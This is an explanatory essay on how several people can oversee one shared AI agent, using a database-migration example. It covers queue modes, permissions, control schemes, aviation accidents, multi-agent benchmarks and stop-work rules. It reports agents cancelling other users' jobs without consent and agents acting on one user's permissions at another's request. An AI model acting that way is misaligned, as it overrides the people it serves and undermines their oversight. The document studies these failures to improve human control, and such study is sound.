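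Asking first is worthwhile when a wrong guess would, on average, do more harm than the wait. Suppose the backup has a one in fifty chance of being unusable, and losing the records would cost €500,000. Deleting them without checking then has an expected cost of €10,000, which is probably far more than a few hours' delay would cost. Copying a table carries no such risk, so the agent should keep copying while it waits for an answer.

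The agent therefore doesn't need to ask at 10:05 whether to respect Ben's ban, but it does need to find out who will check the backup and when. A minute later, Chloe writes "complete the move by noon", which may or may not include deleting the old tables. The agent can't settle this by being careful, so it should ask her in the shared thread and mention the backup check so that she knows why the answer matters.

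The wording of the question affects what the agent can learn. An instruction usually reveals someone's favourite outcome but not their second choice. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that when a robot serves several people, knowing everyone's favourite may not be enough to find the best option for the group. Suppose Ana values immediate deletion at 0.6, deletion after the check at 0.4 and keeping the tables for good at 0, while Ben values keeping them at 0.6, deletion after the check at 0.4 and immediate deletion at 0. Each favourite has a combined value of 0.6, while deletion after the check has a combined value of 0.8. If the agent asks Ana and Ben only what they want most, neither will mention this compromise. Asking "Would it be all right to delete the tables after the check?" would reveal that both see some value in it.

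That question also has only two possible answers, so under a simple majority vote nobody gains by answering dishonestly. But the agent chooses which plan they vote on, which gives it some influence over the result, so Ana, Ben and Chloe should be able to suggest a different plan.

Models don't always ask when they should, so the harness should not rely entirely on them to ask. It could block any deletion while a question about the tables is open. If nobody has replied by noon, the old tables stay, and the agent tells Chloe that this part of the move is late and that it is waiting for the backup check.

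## An instruction that arrives while the agent is working

A model can weigh Ben's ban against Ana's request only once the ban is in its prompt. At 10:05 the agent is still working on the turn Ana started, so the harness determines when Ben's message reaches the prompt. A minute's delay can be harmful if the agent is deleting tables, but it hardly matters if the agent is copying them.

### Four queue modes

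OpenClaw has four settings for such messages, which it calls queue modes. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how they work.

| Mode | Effect on the running turn | When the model reads the new message |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | Continues, with the message added | At the next point where the harness can insert it |
| Follow-up | Continues unchanged | In a separate turn, after the running one ends |
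| Collect | Continues unchanged | In one later turn, together with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | Ends early | In a new turn that starts immediately |

Steering is the default in OpenClaw and, according to Replit's *message queue*, in Replit, a service for building software with an agent. GitHub offers developers both options, and its *steering and queueing* recommends steering for correcting an agent without aborting its turn. The coding agent Amp used to queue messages until the turn ended. According to Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue*, it switched to steering so that the agent acts on feedback sooner and wastes less time on unnecessary checks. Amp still queues requests to ship or review code, because people usually want the agent to finish first.

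That reasoning suits someone who is correcting their own task. It is less clear that Ben should be able to change a turn that Ana started, when she may not know he has written. But a ban on deletions can't wait until the turn ends, because the deletions may be over by then. Chloe's request could wait if she only wanted a report at the end. Amp advises people who find steering too abrupt to begin such requests with "When done, then", which relies on the model to delay acting on them.

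### When a steered message gets through

A model can request several tool calls in one response. The harness runs them either sequentially, meaning one after another, or in parallel, meaning all at once. Suppose that by 10:05 the agent has copied three tables, and the model has just asked it to delete the old versions: invoices, orders and customers. The deletion of the invoices has begun when Ben sends his message. If OpenClaw is running the calls sequentially, this happens:

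1. The deletion of the invoices finishes, because ordinary steering doesn't interrupt a running tool call.
2. Before starting the next call, OpenClaw checks for waiting messages. It finds Ben's and skips the other two deletions.
3. OpenClaw gives the model a result for each skipped call: "Skipped to process an incoming message."
4. OpenClaw adds Ben's message after these results and queries the model again.

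One table is gone and two remain. If the calls run in parallel, OpenClaw starts all three deletions at once and checks for messages only after they have all finished, so it reads Ben's message too late to save any of the tables.

Even if Ben had written slightly earlier, he might not have saved the invoices either. OpenClaw starts the first call in a sequential batch without checking for messages, so that it doesn't discard a plan before any of it has run. If Ben's message arrives while the model is composing its request for the deletions, the first deletion normally goes ahead. Skipping the check makes sense when the agent is reading files, but for deletions it would be safer to check before the first call too.

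Ben can try to speed things up. OpenClaw's browser interface, the Control UI, shows a "Send now" link below a waiting message if the running tool supports interruption. Clicking it interrupts the tool without ending the turn, and the model then reads the message. The effect on a deletion depends on how the agent is carrying it out:

- If the agent is waiting for a script on its own computer, the link stops the script. Anything the script has already deleted stays deleted.
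- If the script is running in the background and the agent is only checking its progress, the link ends the check but not the script. OpenClaw tells the model how to stop the script, but Ben may think he has already stopped it.
- If the tool can't safely stop, the link doesn't appear. The message shows "Steering…" instead, with an explanation when Ben moves the pointer over it.

Timing also depends on the software that runs the model. When OpenClaw uses Codex, it gathers messages for a short period and passes them on together, but Codex schedules its own tools, so OpenClaw can't skip any of them. OpenClaw's *Steer* notes that agents connected through ACP, a protocol for linking outside agents, cannot take input during a turn, so their messages wait. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) reports that on some OpenAI connections, a correction can take effect before the model GPT-6 Astra finishes its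 response. Ben would type the same sentence in each case and probably wouldn't know which rule applied.

### Ben's ban in all four modes

The table below assumes that the three deletions run sequentially and that Ben doesn't click "Send now".

| Mode | Old tables lost | What Ben sees in the Control UI | What Ana sees if she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Invoices | His message waiting, then the agent's answer to it | Ben's message, one deletion and two calls marked "Skipped" |
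| Follow-up | All three | "Queued behind the current turn" | Three deletions, as she asked, and Ben's message waiting |
| Collect | All three | The same as in follow-up mode | The same as in follow-up mode |
| Interrupt | Invoices, unless the abort comes in time | The agent starting on his message | Her turn cut short, and a new one about Ben's message |

The deletion already under way finishes in every mode except possibly interrupt. Even in interrupt mode, aborting the turn may not stop the deletion, because a database server can complete a command it has received after the agent stops waiting for a response.

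The "Skipped" label alone doesn't prove that a colleague has written anything, because OpenClaw also skips calls in order to deliver internal updates, such as a report from a helper agent. It may hide these updates from the conversation. Ana would need to find Ben's message to know why the deletions stopped.

Unlike follow-up mode, collect mode may combine Ben's message with Chloe's. The model then reads both before it starts the later turn, and may notice that the backup check threatens the noon deadline. But OpenClaw combines only compatible messages, and it always gives a Discord message and a Telegram message separate turns.

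Interrupt mode protects the remaining tables best at first, but it also stops the copying, which Ben never objected to. A minute later, Chloe's request to complete the move by noon would abort the turn that Ben's message had started. His ban would still be in the conversation, but the model would now be working on her request. In a busy channel, even a message as minor as "thanks" from a colleague could abort an hour of work.

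### Sent, accepted, read, acted on

Ben needs to know how far his message has got. It passes through four states.

| State | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The system has saved the message | The running turn may end or be unable to take the message |
| Accepted | The running turn has agreed to take the message | A tool call may continue for an hour before the model sees it |
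| Read | The harness has included the message in a prompt to the model | The model may misunderstand it or favour Ana's request |
| Acted on | The agent's next steps follow the message | Later steps may not, for example after a summary drops the ban |

A single "delivered" sign could refer to any of the first three states. OpenClaw acknowledges a message once it has saved it, without waiting to see whether the running turn can accept it. With Codex, seeing a message in the saved conversation confirms only that OpenClaw has stored it, not that the model has read it. Even an accepted message can miss the turn it was meant for. If a request to the model fails while Ben's message is waiting, OpenClaw retries Ana's original task first and gives his message a separate turn afterwards. The retried task could then delete the tables before the model reads the ban.

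Software can also delay an instruction by accident. A note in moleculesai's copy of the code for Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, describes a steering command that arrived minutes late, at the end of the turn, "completely defeating its purpose", because the program had put it in the ordinary queue.

Ben most needs to know whether the model read his ban before the next deletion started. An interface could show this in one line: "The agent read this at 10:05:40, after deleting the invoices." OpenClaw's built-in runtime also has the agent answer each steered message separately. If the agent replies "I'll keep the other two tables until someone has checked the backup", Ben can tell that the model has read and understood his message, but not whether it will remember the ban at 11:30.

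None of these states concerns Ana and Chloe. At 10:20 the agent has read the ban and Ana hasn't. Ana may also read Ben's message in the thread while it is still waiting in the agent's queue. She may then assume that the agent is obeying it and decide not to step in, while the agent goes on deleting. An interface that shows who has read a message should therefore also show whether the agent has.

### What quiet queueing hides

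When OpenClaw can't steer a message into the running turn, it normally queues the message without saying so in the chat. The Control UI shows that the message is waiting, but in a chat app, OpenClaw confirms queueing only if the sender asks for a later turn with the command /followup. It then tells the sender that the message "hasn't changed the work already in progress."

This keeps the channel tidy, and nobody needs a notice when the agent puts off a request for a report. But Ben would take silence at 10:05 to mean that the agent had his ban. If he knew the ban was waiting behind the deletions, he would probably stop the agent at once instead of five minutes later. His colleagues can't tell that the ban is waiting either. When the agent turns to it at 11:00, Chloe may think the move has just hit a new obstacle, though Ben raised it almost an hour earlier.

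OpenClaw treats a typed "please stop deleting" as an ordinary message, so it goes into the queue. An authorised stop command bypasses the queue and reports whether the turn stopped.

The OpenClaw Foundation is more optimistic about the shared queue. According to 凤凰网, it says that the queue coordinates requests and that people can see whether the agent is busy, so they avoid blindly submitting conflicting instructions. If Ben saw that the agent was busy, he would know to expect a delay, but he wouldn't know that Ana had asked for deletions or that one was running. The queue also only puts conflicting messages in order, so the agent may carry out Ana's instruction in full before it reads the message forbidding it.

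A team can also turn off collaborative steering, OpenClaw's term for letting one person's message join another's turn. By default, OpenClaw then queues Ben's message without notice, but the team can have it refuse the message instead. In that case, OpenClaw tells Ben that someone else's turn is still running and that his message wasn't queued. That would annoy Ben, but he would know at 10:05 that he had to do something else. His message might still be visible in the channel, though, and Ana could think the agent had received it. OpenClaw should post the refusal where she can see it too.

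### Defaults that changed in 2026

Steering became OpenClaw's default on 29 April, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a digest of the release notes. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes the software in May, the agent finished all the tool calls the model had requested before it passed on any new message. Ben's ban would not have saved any of the three tables then, even if the deletions ran one at a time. OpenClaw still worked this way in July, but by late November it was skipping calls that had not yet started. The change helps Ben, but colleagues used to the old behaviour could easily misjudge how much a message would stop.

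The September release also lets people find out more through their agents. Unless an administrator restricts it, an agent with the right tools can read and search other agents' conversations on the same Gateway, the server program that runs OpenClaw, including conversations with other users. OpenClaw advises people who don't trust each other to use separate Gateways. The summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) mentions no change to steering, which was still the default in late November.

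On 23 September, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, announced that the next version would use a decision model to choose between steering and queueing, as reported in ClawBeat's *Next version of OpenClaw uses a decision model* (2026). OpenClaw's November documentation doesn't mention such a model.

Letting the model choose between steering and queueing suits a shared agent, because the best treatment depends on the message. Ben's ban should steer the current turn, while Chloe's request for a summary of the finished move should wait. When in doubt, the model should steer, because acting on Chloe's request too early would distract the agent only for a moment, whereas queueing Ben's ban could lead to the loss of the company's records. The model should also show each sender which treatment it chose, since people could no longer work this out from a fixed setting.

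### Whose permissions apply

Once Ben's message joins Ana's turn, the harness must determine whose permissions the agent should use. By default, OpenClaw keeps Ana's identity and permissions for the turn. Ben remains the author of his message, but OpenClaw doesn't attribute the agent's later actions to individual messages.

This makes little difference for the ban, because Ben is asking the agent to do less. It matters more if Chloe adds, "While you're at it, send me a list of customers with overdue payments." Suppose Ana is allowed to read payment records and Chloe isn't. The agent could use Ana's permissions to produce the list, and the payment system's log might then show only Ana's account. OpenClaw acknowledges that a person who steers can influence actions that their own permissions wouldn't allow. Anyone who later investigates the leak would have to match the log against the conversation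 to find out that Chloe asked for the list.

Turning off collaborative steering prevents this. Chloe's request waits for its own turn, which runs under her identity and with whatever permissions she has when it starts. However, Ben's ban also has to wait. The separation is incomplete because the conversation is still shared. The model may read Chloe's request again during one of Ana's later turns, and the queue does not prevent it from acting on the request then.

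Cursor announced another arrangement on 7 December in *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*. An agent that someone starts in a shared place such as Slack runs under a service account, which belongs to the team instead of a person. Nobody's personal passwords or files are on the agent's machine. The agent uses the permissions of whoever is currently steering it. That person also privately receives its requests for approval, gets the credit for its code and pays for its use. Teammates can steer an agent only if they have their own access to the code it works on.

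| Question | OpenClaw, default | OpenClaw, collaborative steering off | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ben's message affect Ana's turn? | Yes | No, it gets a later turn | Yes |
| Whose permissions apply after his message? | Ana's | Ana's in her turn, Ben's in his | Ben's |
| Who answers the agent's requests for approval? | Ana | Ana in her turn, Ben in his | Ben |
| Whose name does the work carry? | Ana's | Ana's in her turn, Ben's in his | Ben's |

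Who receives approval requests could determine what happens to the tables. Suppose the agent asks for permission before the next deletion. In OpenClaw the request goes to Ana, who hasn't read Ben's ban and will probably approve. Under Cursor's rule it would go to whoever steered last, presumably Chloe, who writes at 10:06, a minute after Ben, and wants the move finished by noon. But Cursor's agent tells the channel what it is waiting for, which would give Ben a chance to object.

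Cursor's rule also makes it safer to let colleagues steer. Chloe couldn't get the overdue payments through Ana's access, because the agent would be using Chloe's. But if Ben writes one sentence about a backup and the agent then spends an hour on work that Ana planned, the result carries Ben's name, and colleagues with questions about it would go to him instead of Ana. Cursor doesn't explain in its announcement what happens when two people steer within seconds of each other.

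The new arrangement has exceptions. Cursor's agents still run under a personal account when they are on someone's own machine, in a personal environment, or in a team that restricts cloud agents to individual users. Automated jobs use the team's credentials rather than any one person's. OpenClaw treats everyone who signs in with a shared password as one owner, so it can't tell Ana from Ben. An interface should therefore show whose permissions the current turn is using, since colleagues can't safely infer this from who wrote last.

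A stricter rule would let the agent do only what everyone who has steered the turn is allowed to do. Chloe couldn't use the agent to reach payment records that only Ana may access, nor could Ana use it to act with Ben's permissions. But if Chloe isn't allowed to delete tables, her message about the noon deadline would stop the agent from deleting any, which may be the opposite of what she wanted. The harness could instead check a person's permissions only for the work they add, and let anyone restrict what the agent does. It would then have to tell the two kinds of message apart, and their wording can be misleading. For example, "Skip the backup check" reduces the agent's work but removes the one safeguard that Ben wanted.

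## Who holds control

Permissions limit what each overseer can make the agent do, but Ana and Ben may both have permission to delete tables and disagree about whether to delete one. If they haven't agreed on who decides, the outcome depends on how the harness queues their messages and how the model weighs them. A team can instead decide beforehand who directs the agent at a given moment or on a given subject.

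### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Who directs the agent | What the others must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| One controller at a time | One person, until they hand over | Who has control, and whether that person is still there |
| Priority takeover | Anyone, until somebody with the right to do so takes sole control | Who has taken over, and when they give control back |
| Division by subject | Each person, within their own area | Where the boundaries are, and which steps are waiting for whom |
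| Blending | Everyone, through a combination of their inputs | Each person's own input as well as the result |
| Voting | Whichever side has the most votes | The options, the deadline and the result |
| Elected or rotating leader | One person for a limited time | Who leads now, until when, and how to replace them |

If only one person could control the agent at a time, Ana would direct it from 10:00, and Ben's ban at 10:05 would go to her instead of to the agent. The agent would never receive contradictory instructions. But Ana isn't reading her messages, so the agent would go on deleting despite the ban. Ben would need to see both that Ana has control and that she is away.

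Priority takeover would let Ben act without Ana. Once he takes control, her instructions have no effect until he gives it back. If the interface doesn't show this, she will press resume at 10:20, see no reaction, and perhaps conclude that the agent is broken and start another one. The team also has to decide who may take over. If anyone can, Ana can take control back a second later, and the agent follows whoever pressed the button last.

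Dividing control by subject suits these three people better, since Ben knows about backups and Ana about the rest of the move. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011), give the example of a Predator drone, which a pilot flies from the ground while several specialists operate the sensors. This split is easy because the drone's steering and sensors have separate controls. Instructions in words are harder to divide by subject. Chloe's noon deadline, for example, may or may not cover deletion, and someone who asks the agent to "free up some disk space" may not realise that the request falls in Ben's area.

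The harness could apply the boundary to tool calls so that it doesn't have to interpret such messages. Any call that deletes a table would wait for Ben, no matter who asked for it or how they worded the request. Ana and Chloe would need to see that a deletion is waiting for him, or they would be as puzzled as when he stopped the agent without giving a reason.

### Several people driving one robot

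Lasecki and colleagues built Legion, a system that lets several people operate one computer program as if they were a single user. They recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker watched live video of the program and sent key presses or mouse clicks. Legion combined these inputs using one of five rules.

In the first task, workers had to drive a small robot with a camera around obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away. In the second, they had to copy a handwritten table from a photo into a spreadsheet. The researchers tested each rule ten times per task and ended any run that took over ten minutes.

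| Rule | What Legion passes on | Robot: successful runs | Robot: mean time | Spreadsheet: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | The inputs of one worker throughout | 4 of 10 | 56 s | Not tested |
| Mob | Every input from everyone, in order | 8 of 10 | 206 s | Not tested |
| Vote | The most popular input in each second | 8 of 10 | 232 s | 0 of 10 |
| Active | The inputs of one random worker, replaced after about five seconds without input | 10 of 10 | 166 s | 9 of 10 |
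| Leader | The inputs of the worker who has agreed most with the others, chosen again every second | 10 of 10 | 102 s | 9 of 10 |

Solo control was fast when it worked, but workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect, and nobody replaced them. A team that gives Ana sole control has the same problem if she goes into a meeting. The "active" rule fixes this by passing control to someone else, which was enough for it to succeed in all ten attempts. Choosing the leader by agreement instead of at random made the robot significantly faster. In the spreadsheet task, the leader rule took 78 seconds and the active rule took 100, but that difference could be due to chance.

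Mob control is closest to an ordinary shared thread, where everyone's messages go to the agent in order. It did reasonably well with the robot, perhaps because a repeated "forward" does little harm. Lasecki and colleagues expected it to do badly in a document, where a repeated input inserts the same word twice.

Voting failed in the spreadsheet because there were many sensible ways to begin. One worker might start with the labels while another started with the numbers, and the winning inputs didn't follow either plan. The robot had a similar problem at obstacles. If the majority shifts between left and right, the robot can hit the obstacle even though everyone wanted to avoid it.

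Votes on an agent's work can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team votes separately on three safeguards. Ana wants only to verify each copy, Ben wants only to run the nightly backup, and Chloe wants only to keep the old tables for a week. Each safeguard loses by two votes to one, so the agent works without any, although each person wanted one. The team would have to vote on complete plans to avoid this.

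Even a vote on complete plans may not protect the tables. If Chloe counts deletion as part of the move, she and Ana outvote Ben, and the agent deletes the tables before anyone has checked the backup. Ben is in the minority because he knows about a risk that the other two haven't considered. They should at least see his reason for objecting before they vote.

The leader rule has a related weakness. Legion gives each worker a weight w and updates it every second:

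new w = αw + (1 − α) cos(a, c).

Here, a lists the proportion of the worker's inputs that went to each possible action, and c lists the same proportions for the whole group. The cosine is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they have no actions in common. α is a number below 1 that sets how much the past counts. The worker with the highest weight leads.

Suppose Ana and Chloe choose "delete", Ben chooses "keep", everyone starts with a weight of 1, and α is 0.5. The group's list is (2/3, 1/3). Ana's list is (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.89 and a new weight of 0.95. Ben's is (0, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.45 and a new weight of 0.72. Ben can't become leader, and his weight falls further each time he repeats his objection. The rule made sense for anonymous workers, because one who kept steering away from the kettle had probably misunderstood the task, but a security specialist who disagrees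 with two colleagues may be the only one who has understood it.

The team can avoid this by appointing a leader on other grounds. Legion has a "co-pilot mode" in which the user's own weight is so high that she always leads, and the crowd takes over automatically when she leaves. Ana could lead the migration this way, and Ben could take over during her meeting. When she returned, she would need to see that he had been leading since 10:05 and what he had changed.

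Legion showed workers little about each other. They saw their own last key press, whether Legion had last followed them or the crowd, and a meter of how well they agreed with the others, which determined their bonus. They couldn't see who was leading or talk to each other. The researchers had tried showing the crowd's chosen input, but workers copied it to raise their bonus. Several workers emailed to say the program wasn't following their instructions, and Lasecki and colleagues suspect that those who felt ignored left earlier. Knowing that the group had overruled them apparently didn't reassure workers, because they couldn't see what the others were trying to do.

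### Two pilots, two sticks

Blending matters most when the people sharing control can't see each other's input. On Airbus aircraft with sidesticks, each pilot has a small stick on the outer side of the seat. Flight computers add the two sticks' movements, up to the maximum that one stick could command. If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out. The sticks don't move together, so a pilot can't feel what the other is doing.

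Two features are meant to make up for this. When both pilots move their sticks at once, a voice announces "dual input". Each stick also has a takeover button that gives priority to the pilot who holds it down. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, holding the button for 40 seconds deactivates the other stick. The pilots learn from the announcement that both are steering but not in which direction, which is what they most need to know if they disagree.

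Normally one pilot flies while the other monitors, so it should be clear who has control. They hand over aloud, with phrases such as "I have the airplane". On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris seem to have lost track of who had control. According to a commentary on the cockpit recording in Smithsonian Magazine, the two copilots had no clear understanding about who was flying. The junior copilot was supposed to be flying, but the senior one also steered at times.

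*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes the accident. Ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors, which then gave wrong readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit. When he returned a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in a stall, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It remained stalled until it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

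BEA lists the monitoring pilot's late recognition that the aircraft was leaving its path as part of the chain of events. He could follow his colleague's actions through the instruments (feedthrough), but the speed readings were unreliable, and his own stick didn't move to show what his colleague was commanding. However, BEA doesn't mention the separate sticks in its summary of the causes, and it says there that the crew never diagnosed the stall, so a better view of each other's inputs might not have saved them.

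The connection is clearer in the loss of an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus on 28 December 2014, which Indonesia's KNKT examines in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015). AVweb's *Air Asia Report* summarises the findings. After an electrical interruption, the autopilot disconnected and the first officer flew manually. The captain told him to "pull down". He apparently took this to mean pulling the stick back, which raises the nose. Each time the captain repeated the words, the first officer pulled harder, until the nose pointed 48 degrees upwards.

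Pilots have to lower the nose to recover from a stall. In the Air Asia crash, the captain pushed his stick forward while the first officer was still pulling back, and the computers added the two inputs together. AirlineGeeks' *Final Report of Air Asia Crash Leaves Questions on Pilot Ability* reports that the inputs cancelled each other out. The captain pressed the takeover button twice, for two seconds and then five, but didn't keep it down. He could see the nose rise, but his stick gave him no sign that the first officer was responding to his order by pulling back.

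On a Boeing 777, the pilots' control columns are linked. When one pilot pulls, the other's column moves back too, so the AirAsia captain would have felt the misunderstanding through his own column. Pilots with linked columns can still work against each other. Dubois reports in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* that opposing inputs caused a crew to partly lose control of their aircraft over Paris in April 2022 as they broke off a landing. The link is designed to give way if both pilots pull hard enough in opposite directions, so that a jam on one side doesn't disable both.

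Separate sticks have advantages. They are lighter, they don't block the view of the instruments, and if one jams, the other still moves freely. If a pilot faints against one, the other pilot can disable it with a button instead of pushing against it. Linking the sticks matters mainly when pilots forget the rule that only one of them flies, since the monitoring pilot has less need to feel the other's stick when both follow it. A frightened crew may not speak clearly or remember the button, but with linked controls, each pilot can still feel what the other is doing.

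A typical shared agent is like an aircraft with separate sidesticks, where neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. A notice that "two people are instructing the agent" would be as vague as the cockpit warning "dual input", because neither person would learn what the other had instructed. Showing Ben's ban beside Ana's resume button would work more like linked control columns, which move together, because Ana would see the ban when she went to resume the agent.

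### Why "delete" has no average

Adding two stick movements steers the aircraft in the same direction as averaging them, but more strongly. This can work well when both pilots intend the same manoeuvre. If one wants to turn 10 degrees left and the other 20, a turn of 15 degrees will probably satisfy both. Small errors partly cancel out, and the pilots can correct the result a second later.

Averaging inputs works when they are amounts on one scale, anything between them is acceptable, and mistakes are quick to correct. Steering fails the second condition at an obstacle. If one driver steers left to avoid a tree and the other steers right, the average goes into the tree. Legion also averaged the positions of mouse clicks under some rules. Two clicks on the same button average to a point on that button, but clicks on "save" and "cancel" may average to the empty space between them.

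Ana's "delete" and Ben's "delete nothing" fail all three conditions. The agent could code them as 1 and 0 and average them to 0.5, but it would still have to decide which action 0.5 stands for.

- **Half the tables.** The agent deletes three of the six old tables. Ben loses three that nobody has checked, and Ana still has three to clear away.
- **Half the probability.** The agent tosses a coin. Either Ana or Ben gets everything they wanted, and if Ben loses, the company may lose its records.
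- **Halfway in time.** Chloe wants the tables gone by noon, and the backup check ends at 3 p.m. The average is 1:30 p.m., which misses her deadline and still comes before the check.

Ben has no preference for 3 p.m. itself. He wants the check to finish first, and any time before it ends is equally bad for him. The third is still the most tempting, because time is a real scale and people often settle on a time in the middle.

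If Ana wants the agent to copy 500 rows at a time and Ben wants 50, the team can average the two, and 275 may suit both. No calculation can turn "delete" and "don't delete" into a compromise, so someone has to think of a different plan, such as renaming the old tables first.

### One agent for each person

A team can also give everyone their own agent, so that Ana's agent answers only to Ana. Nobody shares control of an agent, but the agents still share the database. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with 77 scenarios in four environments. Their benchmark, MAMUBench, contains the 74 scenarios from every environment except the merge queue. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message each other.

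| Environment | What the users share | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A computing budget for overnight jobs | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | One or two machines that test code before a release | Value of the code merged in time, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
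| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Personal assistant | A group meal order or booking | Whether the group honours one user's special request | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate |

In the budget test, teams whose agents couldn't message each other reached only 7%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages, with 81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both kinds of team completed. The agents without direct messages still had shared patient notes to work from.

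The difficulty also arises when agents share a goal. *CooperBench* (2026) tested this with pairs of coding agents. According to the benchmark's documentation, pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing both parts. Paliskara and colleagues also found gaps with much newer models.

One cause seems to be that no agent takes responsibility for the whole. As the budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, interfered with other agents' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The software let any agent cancel any job and recorded who had done it, so attribution alone didn't prevent this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it,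 so a good total score can hide that someone lost their work without being asked.

The researchers then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Every version of this helped in the budget test, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the leader's team even beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. But that comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told the leader to put the budget where it did the most good and told the single agent to do its best for everyone.

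A leader without priorities could make things worse. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, the team had time to merge only three of four code changes. Adding a leader with no guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. When the leader and the agents all knew the release manager's order of importance, and the leader began by dropping the last item, the scores rose to 95% and 96%. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents that knew the order scored 97%, but Sonnet 5 agents that knew it scored only 67% until they were also told to drop the last item. Each of these versions ran only about five times per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain.

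This suggests that Ana, Ben and Chloe should agree on an order of priorities before they appoint a leader. If the order were "no deletion before the backup check, then the noon deadline, then tidying up", any of them, or the agent, would know what to do at 10:06. If they only put Ana in charge, she would still not know that the check mattered more than her own instruction.

In the group orders, having a leader made no real difference. The researchers reran orders in which an Opus 5 team had ignored the special request. When only a leader could check out, 47.4% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the team tried again without a leader. The agents often placed the order too early. Across four models, the request had reached the mailbox of the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of cases, but was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. When the researchers blocked checkout until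 the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded.

The same thing could happen to the customer database. If each overseer had their own agent, Ben's agent would have the ban and Ana's would have the order to delete. Ben's agent could send a warning at 10:05, and Ana's could delete the tables before the warning entered its context. Pausing Ben's agent would not help, because Ana's agent is the one deleting. The harness could refuse any deletion until Ana's agent had read its messages, but the agent might still delete the tables afterwards. Even with the request in context, the agents in the group orders honoured it only 56–68% of the time.

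Paliskara and colleagues state that all the people in these tests were simulated. In the budget example, a researcher, Nadia, sends prewritten messages to her own agent and never speaks to the other three users. Real colleagues could call each other when their agents got stuck. They could also assume that the agents had sorted it out. Ana might then learn of Ben's ban even later than she does with a shared agent, because it would appear in her own conversation only if her agent passed it on.

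## Stopping, resuming and overruling a colleague

In a Claude Tag thread, Ben can stop the agent with one click, and Ana can restart it with one message. The two actions are about equally easy, but stopping the agent for no good reason delays the move by perhaps an hour, while restarting it for no good reason may permanently lose the company's customer records.

Workplaces with dangerous equipment often have separate rules for stopping work and resuming it. Hanford is a nuclear site in Washington State owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's *Hanford Stop Work Procedure* (2010) lets any worker stop a job immediately, even if only to clarify the instructions. To restart it, a manager and the person who stopped it must agree on how to resolve the problem. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Vol. 28 No. 12* reports that one employee's concern about beryllium, a toxic metal, held up work at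 Hanford's waste tanks from a Monday afternoon until the next afternoon. Managers lifted the stop after meeting the employee, according to Exchange Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm*.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping isn't always the safe choice. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule on shutting machines down for maintenance, requires an orderly shutdown because stopping equipment can create hazards. It also exempts some work on pressurised gas, steam and water pipelines if the employer can show that service must continue and a shutdown is impractical. Under Hanford's procedure, workers who stop a job must leave it in a safe condition.

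Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Suppose it has turned off the nightly backup to make copying faster and plans to turn it on again afterwards. Stopping it at 10:10 leaves the backup off, perhaps for days. If the agent is halfway through moving customers to the new server, stopping it may send some new orders to one database and some to the other. If it is blocking an attack on the company's network, stopping it lets the attacker carry on.

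New European Union rules for self-driving machines let a remote supervisor stop or start a machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see where it is moving and working. According to the manufacturer ABB, the rules cover machines that come onto the market from 20 January 2027.

Ben should be able to stop the agent without first inspecting its work, since tables could disappear while he reads. The interface could offer "stop now" and "stop at the next safe point", and show him what each would leave unfinished. The harness could also turn the backup on again whenever the agent stops for any reason.

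### The unilateralist's curse

Letting anyone resume the agent is risky even if everyone is careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about situations in which each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. When people in such situations each act on their own judgement, harmful actions happen too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the group. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, who expected a few rabbits to do little harm.

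Suppose that resuming the agent would be a mistake, that any of N = 5 overseers can do it, and that each wrongly favours it with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41.

If any one of five people can resume the agent, and each independently makes the mistake of favouring it one time in ten, the agent will be wrongly resumed about four times in ten. The probability that exactly one of them favours resuming is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 0.33. Requiring two people to agree prevents the mistake in these cases and reduces its overall probability to 0.08.

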